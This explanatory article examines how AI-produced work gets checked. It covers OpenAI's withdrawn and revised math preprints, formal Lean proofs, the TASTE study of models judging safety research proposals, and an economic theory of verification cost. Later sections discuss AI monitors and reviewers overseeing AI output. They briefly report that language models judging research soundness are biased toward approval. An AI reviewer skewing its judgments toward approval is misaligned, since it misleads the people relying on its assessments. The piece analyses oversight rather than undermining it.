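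OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

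The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because specialists are unlikely to have read most of the collection so soon. The withdrawals also show a weakness in the audit rule, which treats each manuscript as independent evidence. If many manuscripts rely on the same construction, they can all be right or wrong together, so finding no errors in 352 manuscripts would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

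About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics. Such a proof spells out every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to search the proof for a sign error, because the program would reject a proof that contained one.

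People still have to read the formal statement that the code proves. Suppose the theorem in a paper is about all networks, but the formal statement covers only networks without loops. The program will correctly accept a proof of this weaker theorem, so a specialist has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the paper. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and important, and anyone who wants to understand the argument has to read it too.

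If checking a manuscript by hand took 20 hours and comparing a formal statement with its claim took 2 (both figures are invented), checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take 14,440 hours. With code for 325 of them, the total would fall to 8,590 hours, a saving of 40%. The 397 manuscripts without code would account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining work, and OpenAI warns in its notes that unformalised results may contain errors.

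Most of this work falls on mathematicians outside OpenAI. The company says it welcomes their review and treats corrections as part of an iterative process. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI, objecting that they had not asked for the work. The mathematician Terence Tao shared the group's statement.

### Judging research that a computer cannot check

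No program can confirm that a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. In each of 92 pairs, models had to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher had strongly preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

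For the human judgments, ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four people scoring each. For every 15 proposals, each person spent 90 minutes reading alone and 60 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner. That adds up to about 90 hours of expert time, or nearly an hour for each of the 92 comparisons that Baig and colleagues kept.

The researchers needed the discussion because their first judgments agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Many disagreements came from different expectations about what would work or views of what mattered, but in 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal. The 77% applies only to pairs with a clear favourite, so experts would agree less often on an ordinary pair of proposals.

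The gap between people and models is also uncertain, because with 92 pairs each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals written in response to different questions. It did worse when both proposals answered the same question, partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the AI could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about 10 minutes per proposal and the AI had no web search.

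Other evidence is more favourable to AI judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI judge agreed with the majority on 8 of 10 pairs, and agreed with individual participants more often than the participants agreed with each other. But with only 10 pairs, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. The participants also came from an online research platform and may have known less about the subject than the researchers in Baig's study.

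Some tasks need even more expert time. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, compared them with 24 researchers who did the same tasks. All had research experience directly related to their task, but the project still paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Although they were doing research rather than reviewing it, a reviewer from outside the field might need similar preparation.

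### Will verification become the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will limit how much the economy gains from AI. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They divide work into four kinds:

| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
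|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues suggest that chatbots, images and short pieces of code were among the first widely used AI products because people could check them in seconds. Longer and more important tasks move into the runaway risk zone, where companies have a reason to use the output without checking it, since they keep the savings while other people bear part of the cost of errors. If they do, recorded hours of oversight could fall as the need for oversight grows.

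The supply of reviewers may shrink too. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so companies that automate junior jobs may later have too few people who can judge the results. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about people who already have the skills, citing the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in. A reviewer whose skills have faded takes longer to find each error, which raises κ.

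*Some Simple Economics of AGI* presents a theory and does not measure how fast the cost of verification is changing. Better tools can lower that cost by reducing the time each judgment takes, so it isn't fixed by human biology. Formal proofs have reduced the checking needed in part of mathematics, and AI support has reduced radiologists' reading workload in Sweden. In debate theory, the number of bits a judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in better verification tools, and they expect AI-generated practice to help people learn skills faster.

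AI reviewers could also take over most of the checking. Suppose 3% of drafts contain an error and an AI reviewer catches 90% of these errors. Only 0.3% of drafts then still contain an error, which is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, so people no longer need to check each draft. If the reviewer catches only 60%, the rate is 1.2%, and a person should spend about 1.7 minutes on each draft. That is far less than 6.3 minutes, although the remaining errors may also be harder for people to find.

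How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's test, automated checks caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. But *rTaste* (2026) cites evidence that language models judging whether research proposals are sound are strongly biased towards approval. AI reviewers can also raise points that aren't worth a person's time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers, and some described an AI's criticisms as correct but marginal or outside the paper's scope.

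Catalini and colleagues' main objection to AI checking AI is that the two systems may have the same blind spots. A human audit can measure how many errors get past both. If people audit 352 drafts that the AI reviewer has passed and find no errors, the combined error rate is probably below 0.85%, whatever blind spots the systems share. The auditors must be able to recognise the errors without relying on the AI, so the remaining human work would take much less time but require more expertise.
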